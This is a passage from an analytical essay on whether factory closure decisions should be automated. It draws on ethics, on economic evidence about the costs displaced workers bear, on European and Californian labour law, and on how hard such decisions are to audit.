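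Catholic social teaching bears directly on closures. In *Rerum Novarum* Leo XIII condemned treating people as things in the pursuit of gain. John Paul II accepted in *Centesimus Annus* (1991) that profit is a sign of a healthy business, but added that a firm can have its accounts in order while it humiliates its people. Francis warned in *Laudato Si'* (2015) that firms harm society when they stop investing in people for the sake of short-term profit. All three passages concern a firm's aims, and an automated system with a broad enough objective might satisfy them. In a speech to G7 leaders in June 2024, Francis went further and raised an objection that would apply even to a system with a perfect objective. He said that machines make technical choices among options, while human beings can decide in their hearts, and that humanity would be left without hope if people's lives depended on the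 choices of machines.

### Judgement and calculation

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had drawn a similar distinction nearly fifty years earlier. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers might make legal or psychiatric decisions and might even get some of them right. But he thought they would make them on grounds that no human being should accept, because a computer has not lived a human life. He argued that some tasks, including any that demand wisdom, should not be given to computers even if computers can do them.

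John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. His answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent, and on this point McCarthy's complaint was partly justified. If a system closes the right factory every time, Weizenbaum would have to explain what the workers lose when it makes the decision, beyond saying that its grounds are alien to people.

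Later writers have tried to specify what calculation leaves out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* argues that judgement draws on imagination and empathy as well as reasoning, and that people who rely on algorithms may come to think that "right" means only the correct result of a calculation. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) say that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. They object that people neglect these considerations when they make the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines are bound to improve on them.

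Suppose a firm would save the same amount by closing factory B or factory C. Closing B would cost 600 workers $10,000 a year each, and closing C would cost 200 workers $20,000 a year each.

| Choice | Workers who lose | Loss per worker | Simple total | Total if a loss twice as large counts four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close B | 600 | $10,000 | $6 million | 600 |
| Close C | 200 | $20,000 | $4 million | 800 |

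If the firm adds up the dollars lost, closing C does less harm. If it gives extra weight to large losses, as many people would, closing B does less harm. Both columns use the same facts, and no forecast can show which is right, because the choice between them is a moral one. A system that "decides perfectly" would have to make that choice correctly too.

A manager has no special insight into how to weigh the losses either. She may do it by instinct and never tell anyone how. If people set the weights openly, a system can at least apply them to every site in the same way. The argument from judgement therefore supports having people choose the weights much more strongly than it supports having them work out the result.

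Still, weights chosen in advance may not fit an unusual case, and closures are rare enough that many of them are unusual. Huq limits his defence of machines to decisions made in large numbers, with enough past cases to learn from, and he counts hiring among them. He also grants that people might fairly complain if a machine settled a moral question. His defence fits closures poorly because they are rare and partly moral, but it fits a large firm's selection decisions better.

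The same limit affects his proposed alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. When a well-calibrated system gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. An auditor could check this over thousands of hiring decisions, but not over the four or five closures a firm might make in a decade.

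### Room to delay, bargain or make an exception

A manager can put off a closure for six months because a big order may come in, or keep on a worker who is two years short of a full pension. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her chance of federal housing assistance when an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one official looked into it.

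Huq, who retells the story, replies that one good exception is little evidence of what discretion does overall. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple formula. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps grew too. In another study, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. Huq adds that the people who ask for exceptions may be those with money or education rather than those with the best case. Nobody has a right to mercy, since it is by definition discretionary.

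These examples concern individuals, but discretion over closures has a similar record. The studies of managers' favouritism found that plants near headquarters or a chief executive's childhood home got gentler treatment. A system that could identify when delaying a closure was worthwhile would be better than an executive who delays closures to favour her neighbours. But with current systems, someone still needs the power to stop a closure when the data omit a relevant fact.

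Automating closure decisions could leave unions with nobody to bargain with. In February 2023 the carmaker Stellantis idled its assembly plant in Belvidere, Illinois, and laid off more than a thousand workers. That autumn it agreed to reopen the plant as part of the deal that ended a strike by the United Auto Workers. An automated system could in principle have reached the same decision by counting the strike as a new cost and recalculating. But a firm may prefer a system that can't change its decision. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the power to make concessions, for example by sending an agent whose instructions cannot change. A firm could do this by announcing that its software picks the plants to close and that no executive can override it.

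This objection applies even if the system makes no mistakes. The better the system pursued the firm's interests, the more the firm might benefit from its not giving in to workers. The objection would fail only if the system also gave the workers' interests their proper weight, in which case they would have less need to bargain.

### From one patient to a thousand workers

Unlike a doctor, who sees one patient at a time, an executive who closes a factory may dismiss a thousand people in a country she has never visited. If she decides from a spreadsheet, she gives them no more recognition than software would.

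She could meet each of a thousand workers for ten minutes in 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. But little that a worker said about herself would bear on whether the plant should close, because the reasons for closing it are the same for everyone there. Susienka's demand for a judgement about one's own case makes good sense for the selection decision. A closure decision has no individual cases to judge, although people can still argue on behalf of the plant and the town.

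American constitutional law has long treated the two situations differently. Huq notes that people have no right to an individual hearing before the state passes a general measure, however badly it affects them. He cites two Supreme Court cases from Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners individually for paving a street, and the Court held that they had a right to be heard. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%, and the Court held that the owners had no such right. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to so many people, they are protected by their power over those who make it.

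A closure is more like the Denver valuation than the paving charge, but the property owners could vote, while most workers can't vote out the board that closes their factory. In some countries, such as Germany, workers at large firms do elect some of the board's members. If a thousand individual hearings are pointless, workers need some collective way to question the people who decide.

It may also be hard to find a person who made the decision. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, with views that differ from its members' views. Suppose three directors agree that a plant should close only if demand won't recover, another site can take over the work, and the savings exceed the one-off costs of closing.

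| | Demand won't recover | Another site can take over | Savings exceed costs | Should the plant close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition separately, all three pass and the plant closes, although every director thinks it should stay open. If the board votes on the closure itself, the plant stays open, but the decision contradicts the board's own findings. List and Pettit argue that a group that wants to act consistently can't always follow the majority on every question. When the board votes by condition, no director can truthfully tell the workers that she thought the closure was right, and nobody bears the moral weight of it, even though the board decided without a computer.

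Automating closure decisions would take something away from workers even at a large corporation, because directors can meet the workers' representatives, hear an objection and vote again. But keeping the decision with the directors isn't enough to give workers someone who can answer them. The firm also has to name a person who accepts the reasons for the closure as her own and has the authority to change the decision.

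In *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution* (2021), the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, called for workers to have a right to human review of high-risk decisions and a right to deal with a person when such decisions are made at work. It also called for employers to have a duty to consult unions about the most intrusive systems. In the United States, a nurses' union has urged patients to insist on a nurse's judgement over a technological assessment.

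Governments have shown most interest in the individual protections. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would add an individual right to challenge such decisions, alongside rules for the systems themselves. These rights would help a worker whom a system had selected for dismissal because of a wrong record, but they would do little for her if the whole plant was closing.

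Huq doubts that individual rights can correct an imbalance of power, because it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered and vulnerable people to use them for collective action. A worker at plant C could insist that a person confirm the closure, but that person would work for the firm. Of the protections the Trades Union Congress wants, the duty to consult is the most likely to affect a closure, particularly if the firm must consult before it decides and loses something by ignoring the answer.

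## The case that the costs and the bargaining rules matter more than who decides

Suppose a chief executive and an automated system are each told to cut a firm's costs as far as possible. If they work from the same figures and make no mistakes, they will close the same plant, and its workers will lose the same wages. Some people therefore think the harm that closures do depends less on whether a manager or a machine decides than on which costs the firm has to pay and whether workers can bargain with it before the decision is final.

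Managers don't behave exactly like a cost-cutting program. They favour plants near home, and managers with little to fear from shareholders close fewer plants. The argument holds as long as these differences are small compared with the costs that both managers and systems ignore. Economists have measured those costs for more than thirty years. Their evidence is relevant to closure decisions, although many of the studies count closures together with other mass layoffs.

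### What displaced workers lose

Researchers measure the earnings lost in a closure by comparing displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs. Comparing a worker's pay before and after the closure is less reliable, because her pay might have risen, or she might have lost the job anyway, if the plant had stayed open. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used employers' pay records to make the comparison with similar workers, and found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms lost an average of 25% of their earnings a year in the long term. The losses began before the workers left. They depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the local labour market and the worker's former industry, so closing a plant in one town may do much more harm than closing an identical plant in another.

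Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American social security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate how much men earned over their next 20 years if they lost their jobs, compared with what they would have earned otherwise. They studied men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and counted a man as displaced if he left in a year when the firm was shrinking by at least 30%. They discounted later losses at 5% a year, so a dollar lost in the tenth year counts as about 64 cents. The average loss was 1.7 years of earlier earnings, but it depended heavily on the unemployment rate.

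| National unemployment rate when the job was lost | Loss, in years of earlier earnings |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5.0% to 5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6.0% to 6.9% | 1.58 |
| 7.0% to 7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

In years with unemployment below 6%, the average loss was 1.4 years of earnings. Most displaced workers find another job, so most of the loss seems to come from lower wages or shorter hours rather than long unemployment. Women lost about 1.5 years of earnings. Men in their fifties lost 24% of their expected earnings over the following ten years, while men in their thirties lost about 8% over twenty. The harm from a partial layoff therefore also depends on which workers are laid off.

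These figures leave out firms that vanished from the records, because a firm can vanish by changing its identification number. They are probably still a fair guide to closures, since the losses were similar when the researchers looked only at firms that had shrunk by at least 80%. The choice of comparison group matters more, since including people who left their jobs for other reasons lowers the estimated losses by about a quarter. Davis and von Wachter prefer the higher estimates, which agree with those from other methods.

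Losses also differ greatly between countries. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, applied the same method to records from seven European countries. They matched each worker who lost a job in a mass layoff or closure with a similar worker who didn't. Five years later, displaced workers in Denmark and Sweden earned about 10% less than before, and those in Italy, Spain and Portugal about 30% less. Much of the gap came from people who never went back to work. In the three southern countries, displacement raised the chance of being out of work after five years by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 5 points in Denmark, Sweden and France.

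Government policy may explain part of this. In an earlier version of the paper, Bertheau and colleagues reported that spending on active labour market policies, such as retraining and help with job searches, predicted a significant part of the differences between countries. That is only a correlation across seven countries, but it suggests that a government may be able to cut the external cost of a closure substantially without changing how firms decide.

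### Deaths and jobs in the surrounding area

Some displaced workers die earlier than they otherwise would have. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania pay records with national death records up to 2006. Among men with long service who lost their jobs in the early and mid-1980s, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If that later increase lasted for the rest of his life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. If 4 in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, a factory closure that dismissed 1,000 of them would cause two to four additional deaths in the following year.

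Firms might have dismissed their least healthy workers first, which would make job loss look deadlier than it is. To check whether this explained their results, the researchers compared all workers at shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with workers at other firms, and the results agreed with their main findings. Men with larger losses in earnings also had larger increases in mortality. But Pennsylvania was in a severe recession, and Davis and von Wachter call these estimates a very bad case.

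Evidence from Europe, where people who lose their jobs seldom lose their health insurance, is mixed. Sullivan and von Wachter cite research that found more deaths after closures in Sweden and after plant downsizing in Norway, but no such effect in Finland. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of sudden firm closures, found that job loss raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, or six additional deaths per 1,000 men.

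A closure may also kill people who never worked at the plant. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, studied 112 American counties that depended on manufacturing and were within commuting distance of a car assembly plant. A nearby plant closed in 29 of them between 2002 and 2009, while the plants near the other 83 stayed open. Opioid deaths followed similar trends in both groups before the closures. Five years after a closure, the counties that had lost a plant had 8.6 more opioid deaths a year per 100,000 working-age adults than the trend in the other counties would predict. The rate in those other counties was then about 12.

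The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 2.6 to 14.6 deaths, because the closures happened in only ten local labour markets. Something else may have gone wrong in those places at the same time. But the researchers found no sign that healthier people had moved away, and the association was much weaker in counties with little manufacturing, as expected if the closures were to blame. The study is among the most relevant evidence on external costs because it concerns closures alone and covers the whole community.

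Researchers disagree about how a mass layoff affects other local jobs. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2020) compared regions in 69 cases where a West German plant cut at least 500 jobs with similar regions that had no such layoff. The affected regions lost many more jobs than the plant had cut, especially at firms in the same broad industry. *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment* (Vom Berge and Schmillen, 2023) used the exact addresses of German workplaces and found that local spillovers partly offset the loss. The difference may be partly due to the size of the layoffs, since a region can absorb 60 workers more easily than 600.

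Laws (2020), in *Localised Employment Spillovers*, found that other firms near a mass layoff in Britain also cut jobs. The effect halved about every kilometre, lasted for at least five years, and was strongest among firms that sell mainly to local people. *How do mass lay-offs affect regional economies?*, which covers small regions across Europe between 2008 and 2018, also found persistent job losses. On balance, the evidence suggests that a town usually loses more jobs from a large closure than the factory had, but nobody could reliably estimate how many more for a particular plant.

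### When counting the losses changes the decision

Suppose a firm can gain $100 million by closing a plant with 1,000 workers who each earn $50,000 a year. The table uses the American averages of 1.4 and 2.8 years of lost earnings, as if every worker were typical of the men in that study. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| National unemployment | Firm's gain | Workers' loss | Gain minus loss |
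|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 8% or more | 100 | 140 | −40 |

A firm that looks only at its own gain closes the plant whether unemployment is low or high, while one that also counts the workers' loss closes it only when unemployment is low. Each rule gives the same result whether a manager or a system applies it. Davis and von Wachter estimate that the loss rises from about 1.6 years of earnings at 5% unemployment to 2.5 years at 9%. On the line between those estimates, the firm that counts the workers' loss would start keeping the plant open when unemployment reached a little under 7%. Individual years were scattered widely around the line, though, so a firm couldn't rely on such a precise threshold.

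Not all of the workers' loss is a loss to society. Part of a worker's pay may be a premium over what other employers would pay for the same skills. When the plant closes, she loses the premium and the firm keeps the money, which economists call a transfer. But if she spends a year without work, or if her skills are useless to another employer, she produces less than before and society is poorer.

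Estimates of the size of the transfer vary. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, found that lost premiums explained only 11% of the earnings that American workers lost after being displaced in the Great Recession, and pointed to lost skills and the loss of good matches between worker and employer as the main causes. Bertheau and colleagues found that the share of the fall in daily wages explained by lost premiums ranged from about 35% in Spain to almost all in Portugal. Their figures leave out people who found no work at all, so premiums would account for a smaller share of total lost earnings.

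The transfer has to be subtracted from the firm's gain as well as the workers' loss, because the firm's $100 million gain already includes the wages it will no longer pay. Suppose that $56 million of the workers' $140 million loss is lost premiums. Subtracting that transfer from both leaves a gain of $44 million and a loss of $84 million, so the closure still costs society $40 million. Someone who subtracted it only from the workers' loss would compare a gain of $100 million with a loss of $84 million and wrongly close the plant.

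Lost earnings are only a rough measure of the harm. They overstate it when someone retires early and enjoys the free time, or when the firm moves the work to another town and hires people there. An early version of the German research, *Spillover Effects in Local Labor Markets*, concluded that the spillovers from mass layoffs seemed negative locally but not nationally. But lost earnings also leave out the deaths and the harm to children. Davis and von Wachter cite several studies in which children did worse at school after a parent lost a job.

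External costs can also change which plant a firm closes. In the earlier site-choice example, the cheapest plan closed plant C and cost $164 million a year. Suppose C is the only large employer in a remote valley, and closing it would do $15 million of harm a year, while closing A or B would do $3 million.

| Choice | Firm's cost | External cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close C | 164 | 15 | 179 |
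| Close B | 170 | 3 | 173 |
| Close A | 174 | 3 | 177 |
| Close nothing | 184 | 0 | 184 |

Closing B is now the best choice. To turn a one-off estimate into yearly figures like these, the firm has to spread the loss over time. At 5% interest over 20 years, a one-off loss of $140 million is equivalent to about $10.7 million a year.

If a multinational counted external costs when choosing between equally expensive plants in Denmark and Spain, the estimates for the two countries would favor closing the Danish one, because Danish workers recover better from losing their jobs. Denmark would then get more closures partly because its taxpayers had paid to help people back to work. That may still be the least harmful choice, but Danish voters might reasonably ask the firm to pay part of that expense.

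### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

In principle, workers and the firm could prevent a harmful closure by themselves. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the most valuable outcome whoever had the legal right to decide. When unemployment is high, the 1,000 workers in the example lose $140 million from a closure that gains the firm $100 million. If the workers instead accepted pay cuts worth $120 million over the coming years, each side would be $20 million better off than if the plant closed.

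Such deals do happen, but the workers may not believe that the firm would gain so much by closing, and the firm has a reason to exaggerate. A 25-year-old who can easily find another job may vote against a pay cut that would be worth it to a 55-year-old. The firm may still close the plant two years later, after the workers have given up the money. The shopkeepers and the town take no part in the negotiations.

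Even when a deal keeps the plant open, the workers give up pay to avoid harm that the firm would otherwise do to them. If the law made the firm compensate them for a closure, the plant would also stay open, but the workers would keep their pay. Legal rules therefore affect who bears the cost even when they don't affect whether the plant closes. They can also make a deal more likely by forcing the firm to show its figures and negotiate before it acts.

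### Charging firms for layoffs

The most direct way to make a firm account for the costs its layoffs impose on others is to tax it for each worker it dismisses, at a rate that reflects those costs. In the example, a tax of $70,000 a worker when unemployment is low would reduce the firm's gain from $100 million to $30 million, and the firm would still close the plant. A tax of $140,000 a worker when unemployment is high would turn the gain into a loss of $40 million, so the firm would keep the plant open. Because the tax would be one of the firm's own costs, it would affect the decision even without a kinder manager or a better objective.

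Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole (2008), in *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection*, worked out how high such a tax should be in a simple model. A firm pays a worker a wage *w* and then learns how much she will produce, *y*. If there is a layoff tax *f*, the firm dismisses her when

*y* < *w* − *f*.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and values her time out of work at $15,000. If she loses her job, the state pays her a benefit of $35,000, which leaves her no worse off. Without a tax on dismissals, the firm would dismiss her if she produced only $40,000. It would save $10,000, but society would give up $40,000 of output for free time worth $15,000. If the tax equals the benefit, the firm keeps her unless she produces less than $15,000, which is the efficient rule. In this basic model, the tax should therefore equal the benefit, which it also funds.

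Blanchard and Tirole's model is about insuring workers. It leaves out harms such as deaths and lost jobs in nearby shops, and these might justify a higher layoff tax. They also considered reasons to depart from the basic result, such as some firms being unable to pay. The United States has a weak version of this tax. States raise a firm's unemployment insurance tax after it lays people off, but only up to a maximum rate, so a firm already at the maximum may pay little or nothing extra for closing another plant.

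The main objection to layoff taxes is that firms may avoid hiring people who would be expensive to dismiss. If a plant has a 2% chance of closing each year, a tax of $70,000 a worker adds an expected $1,400 a year to the cost of employing someone on $50,000, or 2.8% of her pay. Hugo Hopenhayn and Richard Rogerson used a model of the American economy to estimate the wider effects in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation* (1993). They found that a tax of one year's wages would noticeably reduce employment and productivity, leaving people as badly off as if they had lost more than 2% of their consumption. Their model did not include deaths or damage to a town, so it measures the costs of the tax better than its benefits.

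A flat tax on every layoff would also apply to many that do little harm. Davis and von Wachter put layoffs in the United States at about 9 million a quarter in 2011, and think that many, perhaps most, job losses involve little financial hardship. They see this turnover partly as a sign that the economy is good at moving people to more productive work. A tax only on closures or on layoffs of long-serving workers would be better targeted, but it would still be hardest to pay in a recession, when displaced workers lose the most and firms have the least money. A firm might also avoid the tax by putting a failing plant in a separate company with no assets to pay it.

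### Bargaining before the decision

European law relies more on negotiation. Directive 98/59 governs collective redundancies in the European Union, meaning dismissals of many workers for reasons unrelated to them as individuals. It requires an employer to consult workers' representatives "in good time with a view to reaching an agreement". The consultation must cover ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number or soften their effects. The employer must give written reasons for the dismissals and the criteria it proposes for choosing who to dismiss, so the Directive covers both the closure decision and the selection decision. The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally can't take effect until at least 30 days later.

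These duties apply under Article 2(4) whether the decision is made by the employer or by a company that controls it. A subsidiary can't defend itself by saying that its parent never gave it the necessary information. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule in 2009, in a case about Fujitsu Siemens Computers, whose parent had considered pulling out of a factory in Finland. The Court held that the duty to consult begins once a strategic decision within the group compels the employer to contemplate or plan for collective redundancies. The subsidiary has to finish consulting before it dismisses anyone, even if its parent directly instructs it to make the dismissals.

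The duty to consult falls on the employer however it reached its plan, even though the Article wasn't written with software in mind and a program isn't a controlling company. A firm would therefore have little success arguing that it couldn't consult because its system had chosen the plant. It would also have to state reasons for the closure even if the system produced none. It is less clear when the duty would begin, because a system might compare closure plans every night and a court would have to decide when the employer had begun to contemplate one of them. The Directive requires the firm to negotiate but not to reach an agreement, and the firm can close the plant if the talks fail.

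Germany gives workers a stronger right to compensation. In a firm with more than 20 employees, the elected works council can negotiate over whether, when and how a plant closes. The firm makes the final decision, but it can't refuse a social plan, an agreement that compensates workers for what they lose. If the two sides can't agree on a plan, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair imposes one after weighing the workers' needs against what the firm can afford.

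Many social plans pay half a month's wages for every year of service. A worker with 12 years' service and a salary of 50,000 a year would get 25,000, or about a third of the 70,000 that the American estimates suggest she would lose if unemployment were low. Paying all 1,000 workers at this rate would cost the firm in the example 25 million. The firm would still close the plant, whatever the state of the labour market, but the workers would get a share of the gain.

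German law also constrains how firms choose which workers to dismiss. When a firm dismisses some of its workers for business reasons, it has to consider their length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability. Firms often turn these criteria into a points scheme, which might give one point for each year of service and four for each child, and they generally need the works council's agreement to use it. Workers' representatives may accept this simple formula for choosing who loses a job because they have helped to set the weights, and it would make little difference if software added up the points.

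German workers also elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 employees and half of it at those with more than 2,000, although at the larger companies the shareholders can choose the chair, who has a tie-breaking vote. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the one-third rule in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) by comparing companies founded just before and just after August 1994, when Germany abolished the rule for new stock corporations but kept it for existing ones.

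The researchers found that companies with worker directors had more capital and outsourced less work, while wages were not clearly higher and profits not clearly lower. Many economists would expect owners to invest less if workers could claim part of the return. The findings are evidence against the fear that worker directors ruin firms, but only indirect evidence about closures. Worker directors with a third of the votes can ask questions and demand figures, but the shareholders' directors can still outvote them.

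Volkswagen's workers have more power because they hold half the seats on its supervisory board, and a special law requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or relocating a plant. In September 2024 the company said it could no longer rule out closing plants in Germany. After strikes and long negotiations, it agreed with the union in December to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory dismissals and to avoid immediate closures, although car production at its small Dresden plant was to end in 2025. Either side could have used a site-choice model to estimate what each option cost, but the bargaining rules affected how they divided the losses. Much of the loss probably fell on people whom Volkswagen would otherwise have hired.

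### Notice of automation in California

California has chosen a much weaker remedy. Its governor signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, and the law applies from 1 January 2027. Employers in the state already had to give 60 days' notice before closing a workplace with 75 or more employees, moving it at least 100 miles away or laying off 50 or more people there within 30 days. They didn't have to say whether AI or other automation was the reason, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

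The new law requires employers to give notice of job losses caused wholly or in substantial part by automation that replaces jobs. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the notice must include the number, occupations and locations of the workers affected, the tasks the employer will automate and the type of technology. The state will publish summaries. The law doesn't define "substantial part", so an employer that would rather not mention AI may be able to blame falling demand.

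An earlier draft would have required 90 days' notice and given displaced workers first claim on other jobs with the same employer, according to the summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Legislators removed both provisions. They also dropped a requirement to notify the state when automation led an employer to stop hiring for a job, and asked for a report on the subject instead. The final law gives workers information but no money or new right to bargain.

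SB 951's disclosure rules also depend on why the jobs disappeared, not on who made the decision. If executives close a factory because robots elsewhere can do the work, they have to disclose it. If an automated system chooses a factory to close because another site has cheaper electricity, the new disclosures don't apply, even if no person took part in the choice. Since the state's No Robo Bosses Act covers decisions about individual workers, an automated closure decision could fall outside the main provisions of both laws.

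### Delay, and the choice of weights

Notice and consultation take time, and a struggling firm may not have much. In the three-plant example, keeping C open costs $20 million a year, so six months of talks would cost $10 million. A profitable firm could treat this as part of the cost of closing a factory, but a firm about to run out of cash might fail during the talks, and the workers at A and B would then lose their jobs too. Legislators can allow faster procedures in emergencies, but this gives firms an incentive to claim an emergency.

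A deeper difficulty is deciding how much each kind of harm counts. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety measures. Suppose that closing a car plant does cause 8.6 more opioid deaths a year in an area with 100,000 working-age adults. At that value, the deaths alone would cost about $110 million a year, more than the firm in the earlier example gains from closing its plant. Plausible estimates of the number of deaths give a range from $34 million to $190 million. The decision could depend entirely on whether the objective includes these deaths, and on how sure people must be that the closure causes them before including them.

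Firms are badly placed to set the weights given to workers' losses, because they benefit from low ones. A legislature could set them through a tax, or unions could negotiate them, as German works councils do with points schemes. People who say it doesn't matter who decides therefore still have to care a great deal about who sets the weights.

No list of weights can cover everything, either. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield explored this problem in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Economists have long known that a contract can't cover every situation. People fill the gaps with law, custom and common sense, so a worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded for moving boxes may knock the vase over, because nobody included it in the objective.

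The same thing could happen with a factory. Suppose the firm sets the external cost of closing C at $5 million a year because the valley has another large employer. Closing C then costs $169 million in total and closing B $173 million, so the system chooses C. If the other employer announces that it is leaving, the harm from closing C rises to $15 million and B becomes the better choice, but the system will still close C unless someone updates the figure. An executive who reads about the departure in the newspaper might wait. In cases like this, a manager and a system with the same official objective can make different decisions, and the manager's may be better.

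How often managers would do so depends on how the firm pays and judges them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on research by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people whose pay depends strongly on easily measured results neglect the other results. An executive with a large bonus for cutting costs may read the news about the other employer and close C anyway.

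## Whether automated systems decide better

Suppose an executive wants to close plant B and an automated system picks plant C. If the firm closes C, it never learns whether closing B would have been better. Most evidence on whether software decides better than people comes from fields where somebody can check the right answer afterwards, which isn't possible with closures.

### Why a closure is hard to score

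When a decision determines which outcomes can be observed, researchers call it the selective-labels problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court's records show whether he came back. If she jails him, nobody learns whether he would have, so nobody can say whether a program that recommended releasing him was wrong.

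The researchers got around this problem by using data from New York City, where cases go to judges largely by chance and some judges release more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the program pick ten more to jail. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge, so they can compare how many in each group missed court. They estimated that the program could cut crime, which they measured chiefly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

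To repeat this for closures, researchers would need many similar plants randomly assigned to strict and lenient managers. The American anti-takeover laws came closest, because they made some managers more lenient for reasons unrelated to their plants, but nobody seems to have used them to test a system's choices. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that a judge may look like a poor forecaster only because she cares about something the program ignores. An executive who keeps a weak plant open to help the town would look bad in the same way if the test counted only profit.

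There are also too few closures to test whether a system chooses better than managers do. Suppose managers pick the right plant 60% of the time and a system picks it 75% of the time. Even if someone could tell which choices were right, a researcher would need about 150 decisions from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A firm that closes five factories a decade would take 300 years to reach 150. The savings from each closure arrive over many years, while AI developers replace their models every few months, so by the end of a full test the firm would have long since stopped using the software being tested.

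Forecasts can also make themselves come true. If a system predicts that a plant will probably fail, head office may stop paying for new machines there, and the best workers may leave when they hear why. The plant then fails and the forecast looks accurate. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this "performative prediction" and study it mathematically. In principle, a firm considering a closure could easily prevent this by keeping the forecasts sealed or promising to invest as planned whatever the forecast.

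### The 2005 base closures

The closest thing to an audit of a computer-assisted closure decision concerns US military bases. Members of Congress used to protect bases in their own districts, so Congress set up a procedure that limited its power to interfere. In the 2005 round, Defense Department staff drew up options and used a cost model called COBRA to compare what each would cost and save over 20 years. The secretary of defense sent a list to an independent commission of nine people, who could change it. The president and Congress could then only accept or reject the whole list.

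People made every decision in this process. The rules required them to put military value first, then consider costs, savings and local economic effects, so COBRA informed only part of the choice. The commission also removed some large bases from the list, including a naval shipyard in Maine and a submarine base in Connecticut.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the plan before the commission had finished. It called the selection process "logical, reasoned" and well documented but questioned some of the savings, according to Government Executive's *Review questions Pentagon's base closure cost savings estimates* (2005). Almost half of the expected annual savings came from military jobs that the department planned to move elsewhere rather than abolish.

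Seven years later, GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) compared the commission's estimates with the department's 2011 budget figures. The table combines that comparison with construction costs from ENR, an engineering trade magazine, and the 20-year value from FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

| Billions of dollars | Commission's estimate, 2005 | Department's figures, 2011 |
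|---|---|---|
| One-off costs | 21.0 | 35.1 |
| of which construction | 13.2 | 24.5 |
| Net savings per year | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Net value over 20 years | 35.6 | about 10 |

The forecast of annual savings was off by about a tenth, while the one-off costs rose by two-thirds. If annual savings stayed constant, and ignoring interest, the government would need about nine years instead of five to recover those costs.

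GAO found the COBRA model reasonable for comparing options, but in many cases people had entered requirements that were too low. After the work began, the department discovered that it needed buildings nobody had included in the estimates. Moving the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, cost $2.6 billion instead of $1.1 billion, partly because the agency later identified more buildings as essential.

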